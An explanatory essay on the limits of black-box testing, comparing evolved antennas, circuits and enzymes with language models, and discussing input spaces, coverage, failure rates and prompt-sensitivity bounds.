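# How much of the input space can testing cover? Evolved designs and language models compared

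## Testing a design without understanding how it works

In black-box testing, engineers judge a system only by its outputs, without using what they know about its inside. Nearly every engineered product goes through some of this testing. For a bridge or a radio, someone has also worked out from its structure what it should do, and the tests mainly check that theory. Automated search can produce designs that have no such theory. An evolutionary program can find the shape of an antenna, a chemist can breed an enzyme, and a company can train a language model, and in each case nobody may be able to explain in detail why the result works. People trust these products largely because of how they performed in tests, so that trust is justified only to the extent that results on the tested inputs carry over to untested ones.

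### Search in place of explanation

An evolutionary algorithm is a search program loosely modelled on natural selection. The engineer decides what kind of object the program may build and writes a fitness function, a formula that scores a design's performance as a single number. The program generates a batch of designs, scores them, discards the weak ones, makes altered copies and combinations of the rest, and repeats the process. Linden, Hornby and colleagues, whose evolved antenna flew on a NASA mission in 2006, describe this as automated "cut-and-try engineering", in which the computer tries millions of designs while an engineer would think carefully about a few.

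Directed evolution applies the same loop to enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living things. Chemists copy an enzyme's gene with random changes, produce the variants, measure how well each performs the desired reaction, and start the next round from the best, requiring better performance each time. This works even when chemists know little about the enzyme's structure or mechanism, according to *Directed evolution of enzymes at the crossroads of tradition and innovation* (Tomkova, Mirossay and Sedlak, 2026). Chen and Arnold first did it in 1993, with only about 4,000 variants, and Frances Arnold shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the method. A rule of thumb in the field is "you get what you screen for". Chemists often screen with a stand-in chemical that is easier to measure than the real one, and the winning enzyme may then work well mainly on the stand-in.

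A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a piece of text, the prompt. It contains a network of simple calculating units joined by connections, whose strengths are called weights. Nobody sets the weights by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers first feed the network an immense quantity of data, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the network when it makes mistakes. They then refine the model with more specialised examples and with rewards for desirable outputs, typically alternating between refining and testing until the results meet their specification. This loop is much like the chemist's, except that the algorithm calculates which way to move each weight instead of relying on random mutations.

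All of these procedures can produce a working product without anyone explaining how it works, because they score the antenna, enzyme or model only on what it does. Any internal arrangement that raises the score can survive, whether or not a person could understand it.

People can still look for an explanation afterwards. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the AI company Anthropic wrote that a model's strategies arrive "inscrutable to us, the model's developers", then traced a few of them, including how its model Claude picks a rhyme before writing the line that ends on it. Even on short prompts, the method captured only a fraction of the computation, and understanding that fraction took a few hours of human effort for a prompt of tens of words. With explanations this partial, developers still have to rely mostly on tests.

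### Terms, with a thermostat as the example

A household thermostat is a simple example for defining the necessary terms. It reads a room's temperature, compares it with the temperature the occupant has set, and switches a heater on or off.

The thermostat's *input space* is everything it could be given, including the room temperature, the setting and any surrounding conditions that affect its output. Many thermostats let the room get half a degree too cold before switching the heater on and half a degree too warm before switching it off, so the right response to a given reading depends on whether the heater is already running. A dying battery and sunlight on the case matter too. SWEBOK, a guide to the established knowledge of software engineering, similarly includes the system's state in "input" where it matters in its chapter on testing, since a complex system may react differently to the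 same value in different states.

The *operating envelope* is the stated range of inputs and conditions within which a design must work. For the thermostat, it might be rooms between 5 and 35 °C with a battery above a certain voltage. The manufacturer doesn't promise that the thermostat will work outside that range, such as in a sauna. Makers of self-driving cars call nearly the same idea the "operational design domain". *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes it as the boundaries within which a system has to work properly, which for a car can include geography, time of day and the kind of road.

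*Coverage* is the part of the input space about which a set of tests supports a claim. It can include points that were never tested. A tester who has tried a thermostat at 19 and 20 °C, and has good reason to think that nothing odd happens in between, has also covered 19.5 °C. Software testers often use the word more narrowly. ISTQB's *Standard glossary of terms used in Software Testing* defines coverage as the percentage of specified items that the tests have exercised. In that sense, a tester who presses every button on the thermostat once has 100 percent coverage of the buttons, but may have learned nothing about how the thermostat behaves in a cold room.

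The *deployment distribution* describes how often each kind of input occurs in real use. A thermostat in a heated home reads 20 °C every day and 5 °C perhaps once in ten years, when the boiler breaks down in January. Both temperatures lie inside the envelope, which specifies which inputs are allowed but not how often they occur. The two ideas are connected in practice. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) notes that a distribution reflecting the intended operating environment requires, in part, a well-defined domain to sample from.

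The *failure rate* is the probability that one use, drawn from a stated distribution, produces a specified bad outcome. A failure rate quoted without its distribution is incomplete, because the same defect can cause failures more often in one setting than in another. Suppose a programmer used the reading 25.5 °C as an internal code for "sensor disconnected", and the thermostat responds to this code by running the heater to stop the pipes from freezing. A room at exactly 25.5 °C then gets hotter, whatever temperature the occupant has set. If this reading comes up once in 100,000 readings in a cool stone house and once in 200 in a sunny flat, the thermostat has a failure rate of 0.001 percent in the house and 0.5 percent in the flat.

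### Three claims that a test report can support

Suppose a tester who doesn't know about the defect tries the thermostat at every whole degree from 5 to 35 °C, and it passes all 31 tests. The tester could report any of three conclusions, and the tests support some much better than others.

The most modest claim is a point claim, which reports an observation, such as that the thermostat worked at these 31 temperatures. Hillel Wayne points out in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* that tests do establish the absence of bugs for the inputs tested, and that for a function with few enough inputs, testing them all amounts to a proof. Even a point claim assumes that the outputs were judged correctly and that the product will do the same thing next time. The second assumption is less safe for language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they can give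 inconsistent answers to identical prompts, so a passed test may show only that the model got it right on that occasion.

A range claim is the stronger claim that the thermostat works throughout a stated range, here from 5 to 35 °C. This claim is false, even though the thermostat passed all 31 tests. To extend the test results to the whole range, the tester has to assume something about the untested temperatures, for instance that the response at 25.5 °C will be consistent with the responses at 25 and 26 °C. Physics supports this assumption for the temperature sensor, because its electrical resistance changes smoothly as it warms, but nothing supports it for the software, where a programmer can write a special rule for any single value.

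Nelson Goodman's riddle about emeralds illustrates this difficulty, and Reynolds (2026) applies it to AI testing in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*. Every emerald examined so far is green. Each is also "grue", a term Goodman made up for emeralds that are green if first examined before a certain future date and blue if first examined later. Both descriptions fit all the evidence equally well, but they give different predictions for emeralds first examined after that date. In the same way, "works at every temperature" and "works at every temperature except 25.5 °C" both fit the results of all 31 whole-degree tests, and repeating those tests would not show which is true. Similarly, a model's good score on a set of legal questions may reflect legal reasoning in general, or only skill at answering questions that come with the relevant text supplied. More questions of the same kind may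 not show which.

Reynolds names four common sources of support: sampling the target cases directly, deliberately varying the features that might change the result, background knowledge about which differences matter, and repeating the test in a new setting, such as another site or period. A thermostat maker can draw on all four. For a product of automated search, background knowledge seems the hardest to obtain, because much of it is usually knowledge of how the product works.

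The remaining possibility is a rate claim: the thermostat fails less often than a stated rate, say once in 1,000 readings. A claim of this form tolerates defects so long as they seldom come up. The faulty thermostat satisfies it in the stone house and violates it in the flat, while the range claim is false in both. (The implication does run the other way. If a product truly never fails within a range, its failure rate is zero for any pattern of use that stays inside that range.)

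Whole-degree tests can't support a rate claim, because they don't account for how often each temperature occurs. To support one, the tester has to draw readings at random from the kind of home in question and assume that next year's readings will resemble them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) sets out three requirements for any inference from a safety test to deployment. The sample must be large enough to distinguish a real difference from noise, and the test inputs must represent the inputs of real use. Success must extend beyond the particular items in the test, so that a pass doesn't merely show that the model has learned to pass.

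*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), a report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues for the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, from its accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. The two need different calculations. According to NIST's summary of the report, the margin of error is wider for the second because the benchmark's questions are only a selection from that universe. The difference between two models can be statistically significant on the benchmark but not across the wider universe. If someone reports a single percentage without saying which accuracy it estimates, readers can't tell whether it is an observation about the benchmark or an inference about similar questions.

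### How many inputs there are

If the input space is small enough, the tester can try every input instead of inferring from a sample. Suppose the thermostat reads temperatures from 5 to 35 °C in tenths of a degree, which gives 301 readings, and has 51 settings. The heater starts either on or off. There are then 301 × 51 × 2 = 30,702 combinations, which a machine could test in about eight and a half hours at one per second. It would find the fault at 25.5 °C. The range claim would then rest on observation, at least with the battery and sunlight held fixed.

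Testing every input quickly becomes impossible. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ such multiplications, about 18 million billion, and trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years, even at some tens of microseconds each. As long as engineers treated the multiplier as a black box, he argued, they could test only a sample and might miss whole classes of critical cases. This is why he said that testing can be used to reveal bugs "but never to show their absence". He proposed that programmers stop treating the mechanism as a black box and give their programs a structure from which they can demonstrate correctness, but nobody designed the weights of a language model to allow such a demonstration.

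The input space of a language model is also of another order. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Take a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a prompt of 1,000 tokens, which is a page or two of English. Each of the 1,000 positions can hold any of the 100,000 tokens, so the number of different prompts is

100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰,

a one followed by five thousand zeros. A machine that tried a billion billion prompts a second for ten billion years would get through about 3 × 10³⁵ of them, less than one in 10⁴⁹⁶⁴. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, of course. But if only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ made any sense, 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ sensible ones would remain, and the count leaves out every longer prompt.

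Testing might still tell us much about such a system if the tests are sampled from the inputs it will meet in use. Dijkstra observed that a multiplier would perform only a negligible fraction of its possible multiplications in its working life, but that engineers wanted every one to be right because they could not know in advance which ones it would meet. A language model will also meet only a tiny fraction of its possible prompts. Its developers cannot list those prompts in advance either, but they may be able to sample from them, and the usual statistical upper bound on a failure rate, computed from a random sample, does not depend on the size of the input space. It is therefore an open question whether the figure of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ matters, or only how the testers choose their tests.

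## How completely evolved antennas, circuits and enzymes can be tested

An antenna has infinitely many possible inputs because a signal can reach it from any direction, so its input space is larger than the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of a language model. Yet NASA sent an evolved antenna into space after measuring it in a limited number of directions, with sound physical reasons to trust its performance in the others. How much of an input space tests can cover therefore depends on how tightly the result at one input constrains the results at others, not only on the size of the space. This constraint varies widely among evolved antennas, circuits and enzymes.

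### The Space Technology 5 antenna

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission used three satellites, each about half a metre across, to test new technology and measure how solar activity affects the Earth's magnetosphere. The satellites had to communicate with a 34-metre dish on the ground. In *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003) evolved an antenna for this job. It had to transmit at 8,470 MHz, receive at 7,209.125 MHz, weigh less than 165 grams, and fit inside a cylinder 15.24 cm in height and diameter.

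The antenna also had to waste little power. When a transmitter feeds an antenna, some of the power bounces back down the cable. Engineers measure this with the voltage standing wave ratio, the highest voltage along the cable divided by the lowest, which equals 1 if nothing bounces back. The mission's limits were 1.2 at the transmitting frequency and 1.5 at the receiving frequency. At a ratio of S, ((S − 1)/(S + 1))² of the power bounces back, so these limits allow about 0.8 and 4 percent.

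The hardest requirement concerned gain, which is the strength of the antenna's signal in one direction compared with that of an imaginary antenna radiating equally in all directions. The gain had to be at least 0 decibels, meaning the signal was no weaker than the imaginary antenna's, at every angle from 40 to 80 degrees from the antenna's axis and all the way round it.

The evolutionary program evaluated each candidate antenna in a simulator. It calculated the gain every 5 degrees, from 40 to 90 degrees off the axis and around the full circle, for a total of 11 × 72 = 792 directions. It lowered a design's score for each direction where the gain fell below 0.5 decibels. The engineers set this target slightly above the real requirement to allow for errors in the simulation.

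A simulator also models every antenna exactly as specified, but a workshop can't build one that precisely. The program therefore scored each design several times, with small random changes to the joint angles and wire thickness, and kept only the worst score. This stops the search from favouring designs that need impossibly exact dimensions, although testing several random copies can't guarantee that the next copy will work. Antennas evolved this way also tended to work over a broader range of frequencies.

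Lohn and colleagues then built the best design and measured it in an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb radio waves to prevent echoes. They reported that the antenna complied fully with the mission's requirements. The gain measurements supported this, but the reflection readings were slightly above the limits. Lohn and colleagues blamed a mismatch in the test equipment and predicted that the values would fall within the limits once they had corrected it. The claim of full compliance therefore still rested partly on a prediction, which another measurement could check.

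During this antenna's flight-qualification tests, NASA moved the mission to a much lower orbit. The ground station could now appear almost straight along the antenna's axis, so the mission added a requirement of at least −5 decibels from 0 to 40 degrees. The first antenna could not meet it. Linden and colleagues explain that its four identical arms, each turned 90 degrees from the next, produce no signal along the axis because of their symmetry, so the engineers didn't need a new test to see the problem. They switched to a single unbranched arm, changed the fitness function, and had a new prototype within a month. According to NASA's summary, *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, they built and tested two new antennas, and one flew.

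The first antenna had passed its gain tests, and those results remained true. They covered an operating envelope that the mission no longer used.

### Why a finite grid covers the directions between its points

A 5-degree grid could in principle miss a weak spot between grid points. Whether it can in practice depends on how sharply an antenna's signal can change with direction.

A tester can carry a probe in a circle around the antenna and record the radio field. The recording is a sum of simple waves: a constant part, a wave that rises and falls once per lap, another that does so twice, and so on. If no wave in the sum rises and falls more than N times per lap, 2N + 1 numbers describe the entire recording, one for the constant part and two for each wave (its height and its position). Measuring the field at 2N + 1 evenly spaced angles therefore gives the tester as many equations as unknowns,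 enough to calculate the field at every angle in between. This is the sampling theorem. The calculation will reveal any dip between two measured points, because it doesn't assume that the field between them resembles the field at those points.

The theorem is useful only if N is finite and reasonably small, and the size of the antenna ensures this. On a sphere of radius r enclosing the antenna, a component of the field that rises and falls n times around the sphere has ripples of length 2πr/n. If the ripples are much shorter than the wavelength λ, the component fades close to the antenna instead of travelling outwards. This starts to happen at about n = 2πr/λ, or kr, where k = 2π/λ. Stancil (2025) states in *Multipath-Enhanced Measurement of Antenna Patterns* that contributions from components with n above kr fall off rapidly as n increases.

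The falling-off is rapid but not instant, so engineers add a margin. The usual rule is N = kr + 10, which both Bangun and Culotta-López (2022), in *Optimizing Sensing Matrices for Spherical Near-Field Antenna Measurements*, and *Compressive Sensing with Wigner D-functions on Subsets of the Sphere* (2022) give. Over a whole sphere, instead of a single circle, there are 2n + 1 independent patterns for each n, and each comes in an electric and a magnetic version. The total number of components is therefore

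2 × (3 + 5 + 7 + … + (2N + 1)) = 2N(N + 2).

At 8.47 GHz the wavelength is 3.54 cm, so k is about 1.775 per centimetre. For a radius of 7.6 cm, half the width of the permitted cylinder, kr is 13.5 and N is about 24. For the satellite's body, which is 54 cm wide, kr is 48 and N is about 58. The body's metal surface also affects the signal. Linden and colleagues measured the final gain patterns with antennas mounted on a mock-up of the spacecraft.

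| | Antenna alone | Spacecraft body |
|---|---|---|
| Radius | 7.6 cm | 27 cm |
| N = kr + 10 | 24 | 58 |
| Independent components, 2N(N + 2) | 1,248 | 6,960 |
| Largest spacing, 360°/(2N + 1) | 7.3° | 3.1° |

Some 1,250 numbers thus describe the antenna's signal in all of its infinitely many directions. Yaghjian (1986), in *An Overview of Near-Field Antenna Measurements*, gives a slightly different rule for the spacing, λ/2(r + λ) in radians, which yields 9.1 degrees for the antenna and 3.3 degrees for the body. By either rule, the 5-degree grid is fine enough for the antenna alone and too coarse for the antenna on its spacecraft. (Using half the width is a little generous. A sphere that reached the corners of the permitted cylinder would raise N to about 30, and one around the whole satellite, which is 48 cm high, would raise it to about 74.)

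However, the theorem applies to measurements of the field itself, including its phase (the wave's position in its cycle). The fitness function used only gain, which depends on the square of the field's strength. Squaring a wave that rises and falls N times per full turn can produce one that does so 2N times, so a tester who records only gain needs points about twice as close together. With N = 24, the points must be 3.7 degrees apart, and the 5-degree grid is too coarse even for the antenna alone. With Stancil's less cautious cutoff of kr, rounded up to 14, they can be 6.3 degrees apart, and the grid is sufficient. But Stancil also cites a calculation for a small source at kr = 30 in which stopping at kr left out about 3 percent of the power. The fitness grid was therefore probably a good guide for the search, but it doesn't establish the gain in every direction between its points.

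A full measurement could supply that proof quickly. Yaghjian estimates that it takes about 2(kr + 2π)² points for each of two polarisations, the two independent orientations of the wave. That is about 780 points per polarisation for the antenna and 5,900 for the spacecraft. At one point per second, the antenna would take 26 minutes and the spacecraft a little over three hours, at each frequency. A computer can work out all the components from those readings, then use them to calculate the field anywhere outside the sphere, including at a dish on the ground.

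None of this requires understanding the antenna. The limit on N follows from Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism, and from the size of the sphere, so it applies equally to a textbook design and to a bent wire that no engineer would have drawn. Physics therefore gives testers the background knowledge they usually lack about products of automated search. No such law governs software, as the thermostat's fault at 25.5 °C showed.

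Yaghjian's theory covers only antennas that operate at a fixed frequency and respond in proportion to the signal fed into them. He excludes "highly supergain" designs, which store unusually strong fields around themselves. Reflections from the room or a slightly misplaced probe can also cause measurement errors. The theorem covers only untested directions, so if heat or launch vibration could bend the wires, engineers have to test for that separately. But an antenna has only a few such conditions, and NASA could state most of them in advance.

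### Thompson's tone discriminator

An evolved electronic circuit can depend on conditions that nobody thought to state. In the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* described a circuit that distinguishes a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. He evolved it on a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of small logic cells that a computer can rewire by loading a string of bits. The circuit had a corner of 100 cells, which took 1,800 bits to configure, and no clock for timing the tones. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones vary, and many people thought the task impossible.

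Thompson tested every candidate circuit on the real chip instead of in a simulator. Each circuit received five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and its score depended on how much its average output voltage differed between the two tones. With 50 circuits per generation and five seconds per test, 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. By the end, the output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts whenever the tone changed.

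The selection had used only two frequencies, so Thompson afterwards tried others, from about 0.6 to 31 kHz. The output stayed at 5 volts above 4.5 kHz and at 0 below 1.6 kHz. In between, it pulsed from one voltage to the other, spending more time at 0 as the frequency fell. The circuit therefore handled a wide range of frequencies that had not been used in its evolution, although a circuit that gave the right output only at the original two would have scored just as well.

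Thompson found that only 32 of the circuit's 100 cells mattered. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when he held them at a constant value. He suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, effects that conventional designers take care to exclude.

Such a circuit can depend on any physical property of the chip, including its temperature. During evolution, the chip's case had stayed within about 5 degrees of 31 °C. The circuit worked perfectly over that range, and Thompson thought that "no more could reasonably be expected of it". He also tested it outside that range, heating the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb and cooling it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. At both temperatures, the frequencies at which the output switched had shifted enough to cause errors. The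 output occasionally dropped to 0 volts for a moment during the 10 kHz tone when the chip was hot, and it made the opposite error during the 1 kHz tone when the chip was cold.

He also loaded the last generation of circuits into a different corner of the same chip. The previously best circuit scored about 7 percent lower there, but another member of the population came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score. After 100 more generations, performance was perfect again. When he moved this new population back to the original corner, its best circuit also got worse.

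These two weaknesses call for different kinds of testing. Temperature is a single quantity, and in Thompson's three measurements it moved the response curve steadily in one direction. A tester could take readings at several temperatures and estimate fairly well where the circuit would stop working. Chips differ from one another in a great many tiny delays and capacitances, so a tester can't interpolate between two chips that passed to predict how a third will behave. If the circuit works on five chips, those five are a sample from the production line and support only a statistical claim about a sixth.

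Thompson proposed testing each candidate during evolution on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and voltages, and scoring it on its ability to work under all of these conditions. This resembles scoring the NASA antenna by its worst copy, except that Thompson's variation would be real rather than simulated. He warned that the method might not work, because he could not expose the circuits to every combination of conditions. But he saw good reason to think that evolution could find a general solution more easily than a collection of special ones.

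Thompson went on to build such a system, the "Evolvatron", which Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) describe in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*. It exposed the evolving circuits to a controlled range of harsh conditions, which he called the operational envelope. Thompson and Layzell (2000), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, pursued the same aim. A circuit that had to work on ten chips at different temperatures as it evolved provides some evidence about chips in general, while a circuit evolved on a single chip provides evidence only about that chip. However, someone still has to choose the conditions, and the circuit can come to depend on any condition that nobody varies.

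This line of research nearly stopped when the manufacturer discontinued Thompson's type of chip, because makers of newer chips kept the meaning of the configuration bits secret. Hobbyists later decoded the format of a cheap modern chip, and Whitley and colleagues built an open-source platform on it. They used it to evolve a pulse generator modelled on one of Thompson's earlier circuits, then loaded the circuit onto three other chips of the same model. It produced no output on two of them and ran at a completely different frequency on the third. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output dropped to zero. Cooling it to 7 °C in a refrigerator stopped the output until the chip warmed up again.

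Whitley and colleagues also loaded a simple oscillator that they had designed by hand onto four chips. It ran on all of them, at frequencies between 9.37 and 9.91 MHz, a spread of about 6 percent. The same kind of modest difference between chips determined whether the evolved circuit worked at all. This was only one evolved circuit on a handful of chips, and it may have been especially fragile, since it pulsed irregularly even on the chip where it had evolved. It also shows that physical systems do not always respond smoothly to change. Heating Thompson's circuit by about 12 degrees changed its response a little, but Whitley's evolved circuit, when heated further, stopped altogether past a certain point. A tester who tried only mild temperatures would not have found that point.

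*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports evolving a tone discriminator on a modern chip, using equipment that could load over 130 times more circuits per second than earlier attempts. At that speed, selection across many chips and temperatures could take much less time.

An alternative is to evolve each circuit for a narrower range of conditions. NASA Tech Briefs reported in 2004 that researchers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory had evolved a logic gate in simulation to work at 27 °C. Its response deteriorated as they raised the temperature to 180 °C, so they evolved a new gate for 180 °C. They proposed covering a very wide temperature range with a set of circuits, each for a small part of it. Engineers could then test each circuit thoroughly over its own part of the range, provided that the equipment switches to the right circuit in time.

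### An enzyme in a factory and an enzyme in a genome

Chemists who breed enzymes can often choose what the enzymes will encounter. *Biocatalytic Asymmetric Synthesis of Chiral Amines from Ketones Applied to Sitagliptin Manufacture* (Savile, Janey and colleagues, 2010) describes breeding a transaminase, an enzyme that transfers a nitrogen-containing group from one molecule to another, to make the diabetes drug sitagliptin. Sitagliptin can exist in two mirror-image forms, but only one is the drug, and manufacturers had been using a catalyst containing the metal rhodium to produce the right one.

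Savile and colleagues started with a natural enzyme that had no detectable activity on the starting material, a bulky molecule called prositagliptin ketone. They enlarged the pocket where the enzyme holds its target, working first with a smaller relative of the ketone, until they had a variant with slight activity on prositagliptin ketone itself. They then evolved this variant further, making the screening conditions more like those of a factory as the enzyme improved.

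The final enzyme worked at about 45 °C in a liquid that was half organic solvent, which would disable many natural enzymes. Six grams of enzyme per litre converted 200 grams of ketone per litre, with a 92 percent yield. The product had an enantiomeric excess above 99.95 percent, so fewer than one molecule in 4,000 had the wrong handedness. Compared with the rhodium process, the enzyme process increased overall yield by 10 to 13 percent and daily output per litre of reactor by 53 percent, and reduced waste by 19 percent.

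The factory gives this enzyme only one ketone and controls the temperature, acidity, solvent and concentrations, so its range of operating conditions is about as closed as it could be. Within ordinary limits, the reaction speed changes gradually with each of these conditions, so a modest number of trial batches can map the region around the chosen settings. Too much heat destroys the enzyme, and it can fail abruptly as the temperature rises, but chemists can find that temperature by experiment and stay below it.

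A chemical test also includes very many trials. One litre of the mixture holds about 3 × 10²³ molecules of ketone, and an analysis of the product averages over everything the enzyme did to them. Molecules of the wrong form do no harm as long as their share stays below a limit, and the manufacturer can measure that share in every batch before selling it.

Savile and colleagues found that their evolved transaminases also worked on a broad range of other ketones. Nobody has to test the enzyme on all of them to trust the sitagliptin process, because they never enter the vat. If a company sold the same enzyme as a general-purpose tool, each customer's ketone would be a new input. The sitagliptin results would be only a rough guide, because a small change to a molecule can determine whether it fits the enzyme's pocket, as it did with the starting enzyme.

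Genome-editing enzymes have a far more open task. Cas9, a protein from bacteria, cuts DNA at sites that match a guide RNA, about 20 letters of which the user can choose. It can also cut at sites that match imperfectly, and these off-target cuts may damage healthy genes. In *A highly specific SpCas9 variant is identified by in vivo screening in yeast* (2018), Casini and colleagues randomly mutated one region of Cas9 and screened the variants in yeast cells for ones that cut the intended site but not a similar one. They then combined four useful mutations into a variant they named evoCas9.

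The yeast test involved very few sites, while a human genome contains a great many. Cas9 usually needs two Gs in a particular position next to the matching stretch, and the genome has roughly 300 million places that satisfy this. If the genome were a random sequence of letters, the expected number of those places that differ from a given guide in at most m of its 20 letters would be

3 × 10⁸ × (sum over i from 0 to m of C(20, i) × 3ⁱ) / 4²⁰,

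where C(20, i) is the number of ways to choose which i letters differ. This gives about 120 places with up to four differences and almost 9,000 with up to six. Real genomes contain repeated sequences, so the actual numbers vary a great deal from guide to guide.

A computer can list all of these places, which it can't do for a language model's prompts. But nobody can reliably predict which ones the enzyme will cut, and results at a few sites don't determine the others the way an antenna's readings do. Researchers therefore search the whole genome by experiment. A widely used method is GUIDE-seq, which Tsai, Zheng and colleagues introduced in *GUIDE-seq enables genome-wide profiling of off-target cleavage by CRISPR-Cas nucleases* (2015). Researchers add short, recognisable pieces of DNA to living cells along with the editor. When the enzyme cuts the genome, the cell's repair machinery sometimes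 inserts one of these tags into the break, and sequencing the DNA next to the tags reveals where the cuts occurred. The prediction programs of the time had missed most of the off-target sites that Tsai, Zheng and colleagues found.

Casini and colleagues ran a search of this kind with eight guides, and for four of them they detected no off-target sites with evoCas9. How much this result shows depends on the assay's sensitivity. GUIDE-seq can detect sites that the enzyme alters in roughly 0.1 percent of DNA copies, and ordinary sequencing has difficulty confirming much rarer changes because its own errors occur at a similar rate. A patient may receive some 200 million edited blood stem cells. If the enzyme altered a site in 0.05 percent of them, 100,000 cells would carry the change, and the assay could easily miss it. A manufacturer can tolerate a small share of faulty sitagliptin molecules,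 but a single cell with the wrong mutation could in principle grow into a cancer.

The assay also examines only the genome of the cells in the dish. Any two people differ at millions of positions, and one changed letter can create a cutting site that the tested cells lack. *Human genetic diversity alters off-target outcomes of therapeutic gene editing* (Cancellieri, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes such a case for a guide used in treating sickle cell disease. A variant found in 4.5 percent of gene copies in populations of African ancestry completes the short sequence that Cas9 needs next to its target. In blood stem cells from a carrier, ordinary Cas9 cut only the copy with the variant. A more selective version of Cas9 reduced this unintended cutting.

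The variant has a frequency of 4.5 percent, so about one person in eleven from these populations carries it. If a laboratory tested cells from ten randomly chosen donors, there would be about a 40 percent chance that none of them carried the variant. A more sensitive assay would not help, because the site would not exist in those cells. Researchers can search databases of known variants, as Cancellieri and colleagues did, or sequence the patient's own genome before treatment and check the suspicious sites. The second option reduces the genomes that testing must cover from those of everyone who might receive the therapy to one person's, which makes the task much more like the factory's.

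Random mutation and screening produced both the transaminase and evoCas9, so the design method can't explain why one is so much easier to test than the other. Tests can cover nearly all of the transaminase's operating conditions because its manufacturer uses it for one reaction under controlled conditions, and its chemistry changes gradually around them. The antenna's coverage likewise comes from a short specification and the physics of radio waves. Thompson's circuit also came from an evolutionary search, but it had no such protection when it was moved a few millimetres across its chip. If someone injected the same transaminase into a patient's bloodstream, it would meet thousands of molecules it hadn't been tested with, and most of the evidence from the factory would no longer apply.

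## Why a grid of tests cannot cover language model prompts

Physics limits how sharply an antenna's signal can vary, so a finite set of measurements can establish the signal in every direction. To cover prompts in the same way, a tester would need a measure of how far apart two prompts are and a limit on how much a model's behaviour can change over a given distance. Distances between prompts are easy to invent, but the limits researchers have calculated so far are too loose to be useful.

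### What interpolation needs

Mathematicians write such a limit as

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × d(x, y),

where f(x) is the measured behaviour at input x, d(x, y) is the distance between two inputs, and L, the Lipschitz constant, is a ceiling on how fast the behaviour can change. Suppose the error of a thermostat's sensor can change by at most 0.1 °C per degree of room temperature, so L = 0.1. A tester measures the error at every whole degree and never finds more than 0.2 °C. No temperature in the range is more than half a degree from a measured one, so the error can't exceed 0.25 °C anywhere. Without a value for L, the same measurements would establish nothing about the temperatures in between.

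The number of tests in a grid grows exponentially with the number of quantities that vary. Testing ten levels of one quantity takes ten tests, but testing every combination of ten levels for 20 quantities takes 10²⁰. An antenna's direction involves only two angles, while a prompt of 1,000 tokens can vary in 1,000 positions.

Measuring the distance between prompts is a problem too. "Can I take this with alcohol?" and "Can I take this without alcohol?" differ by three letters but may need opposite answers, while two questions with few words in common can mean the same thing. A distance based on meaning would work better, but testers would need a program to measure it, probably another language model, and they would have to test that program as well.

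### The discontinuity argument

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that "continuity assumptions cannot be used in validating software", because digital systems generally turn inputs into outputs discontinuously. The thermostat's fault at 25.5 °C is an example. A mechanical thermostat couldn't have this fault, because its metal strip bends gradually as it warms.

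If a bridge holds twice its normal load, engineers can infer that it will hold the normal load, because load is an identifiable stress and less of it is safer. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that software failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events instead of too much of some stress, so the same inference doesn't work for software. A booking system that handles 10,000 customers at once may still crash when one of them has an apostrophe in her name.

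They were writing about conventional programs, and language models differ in a way that might help. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, then mostly multiplies, adds and applies smooth functions. A tiny change in those numbers produces only a small change in the output, so in this sense the model is more continuous than the thermostat's software. But a user can't make a change that small. Even replacing one token with another makes a larger jump in the numbers, so the relevant measure is how much the output can change over jumps of that size.

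In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) estimated a ceiling on how much the log probability of a model's next token can change between two prompts with the same meaning. They multiplied the distance between the model's internal representations of the prompts by the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in the representation. If the ceiling were close to zero, the two prompts would have to give nearly the same output. They tested models of up to 4 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), putting each question into 12 equivalent templates. In one model, Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts started near zero and grew to about 70 as they passed through the layers. In an image classifier examined for comparison, the representations of pictures of the same kind of object mostly moved closer together. When Liu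 and Chu forced the representations of two equivalent prompts to be identical at one layer, the language model's sensitivity to wording fell.

The calculation is an approximation that is reliable only for short distances, so at a distance of 70 it is hardly an upper bound. A high bound also shows only that this kind of reasoning can't rule out a difference between the outputs, not that they differ.

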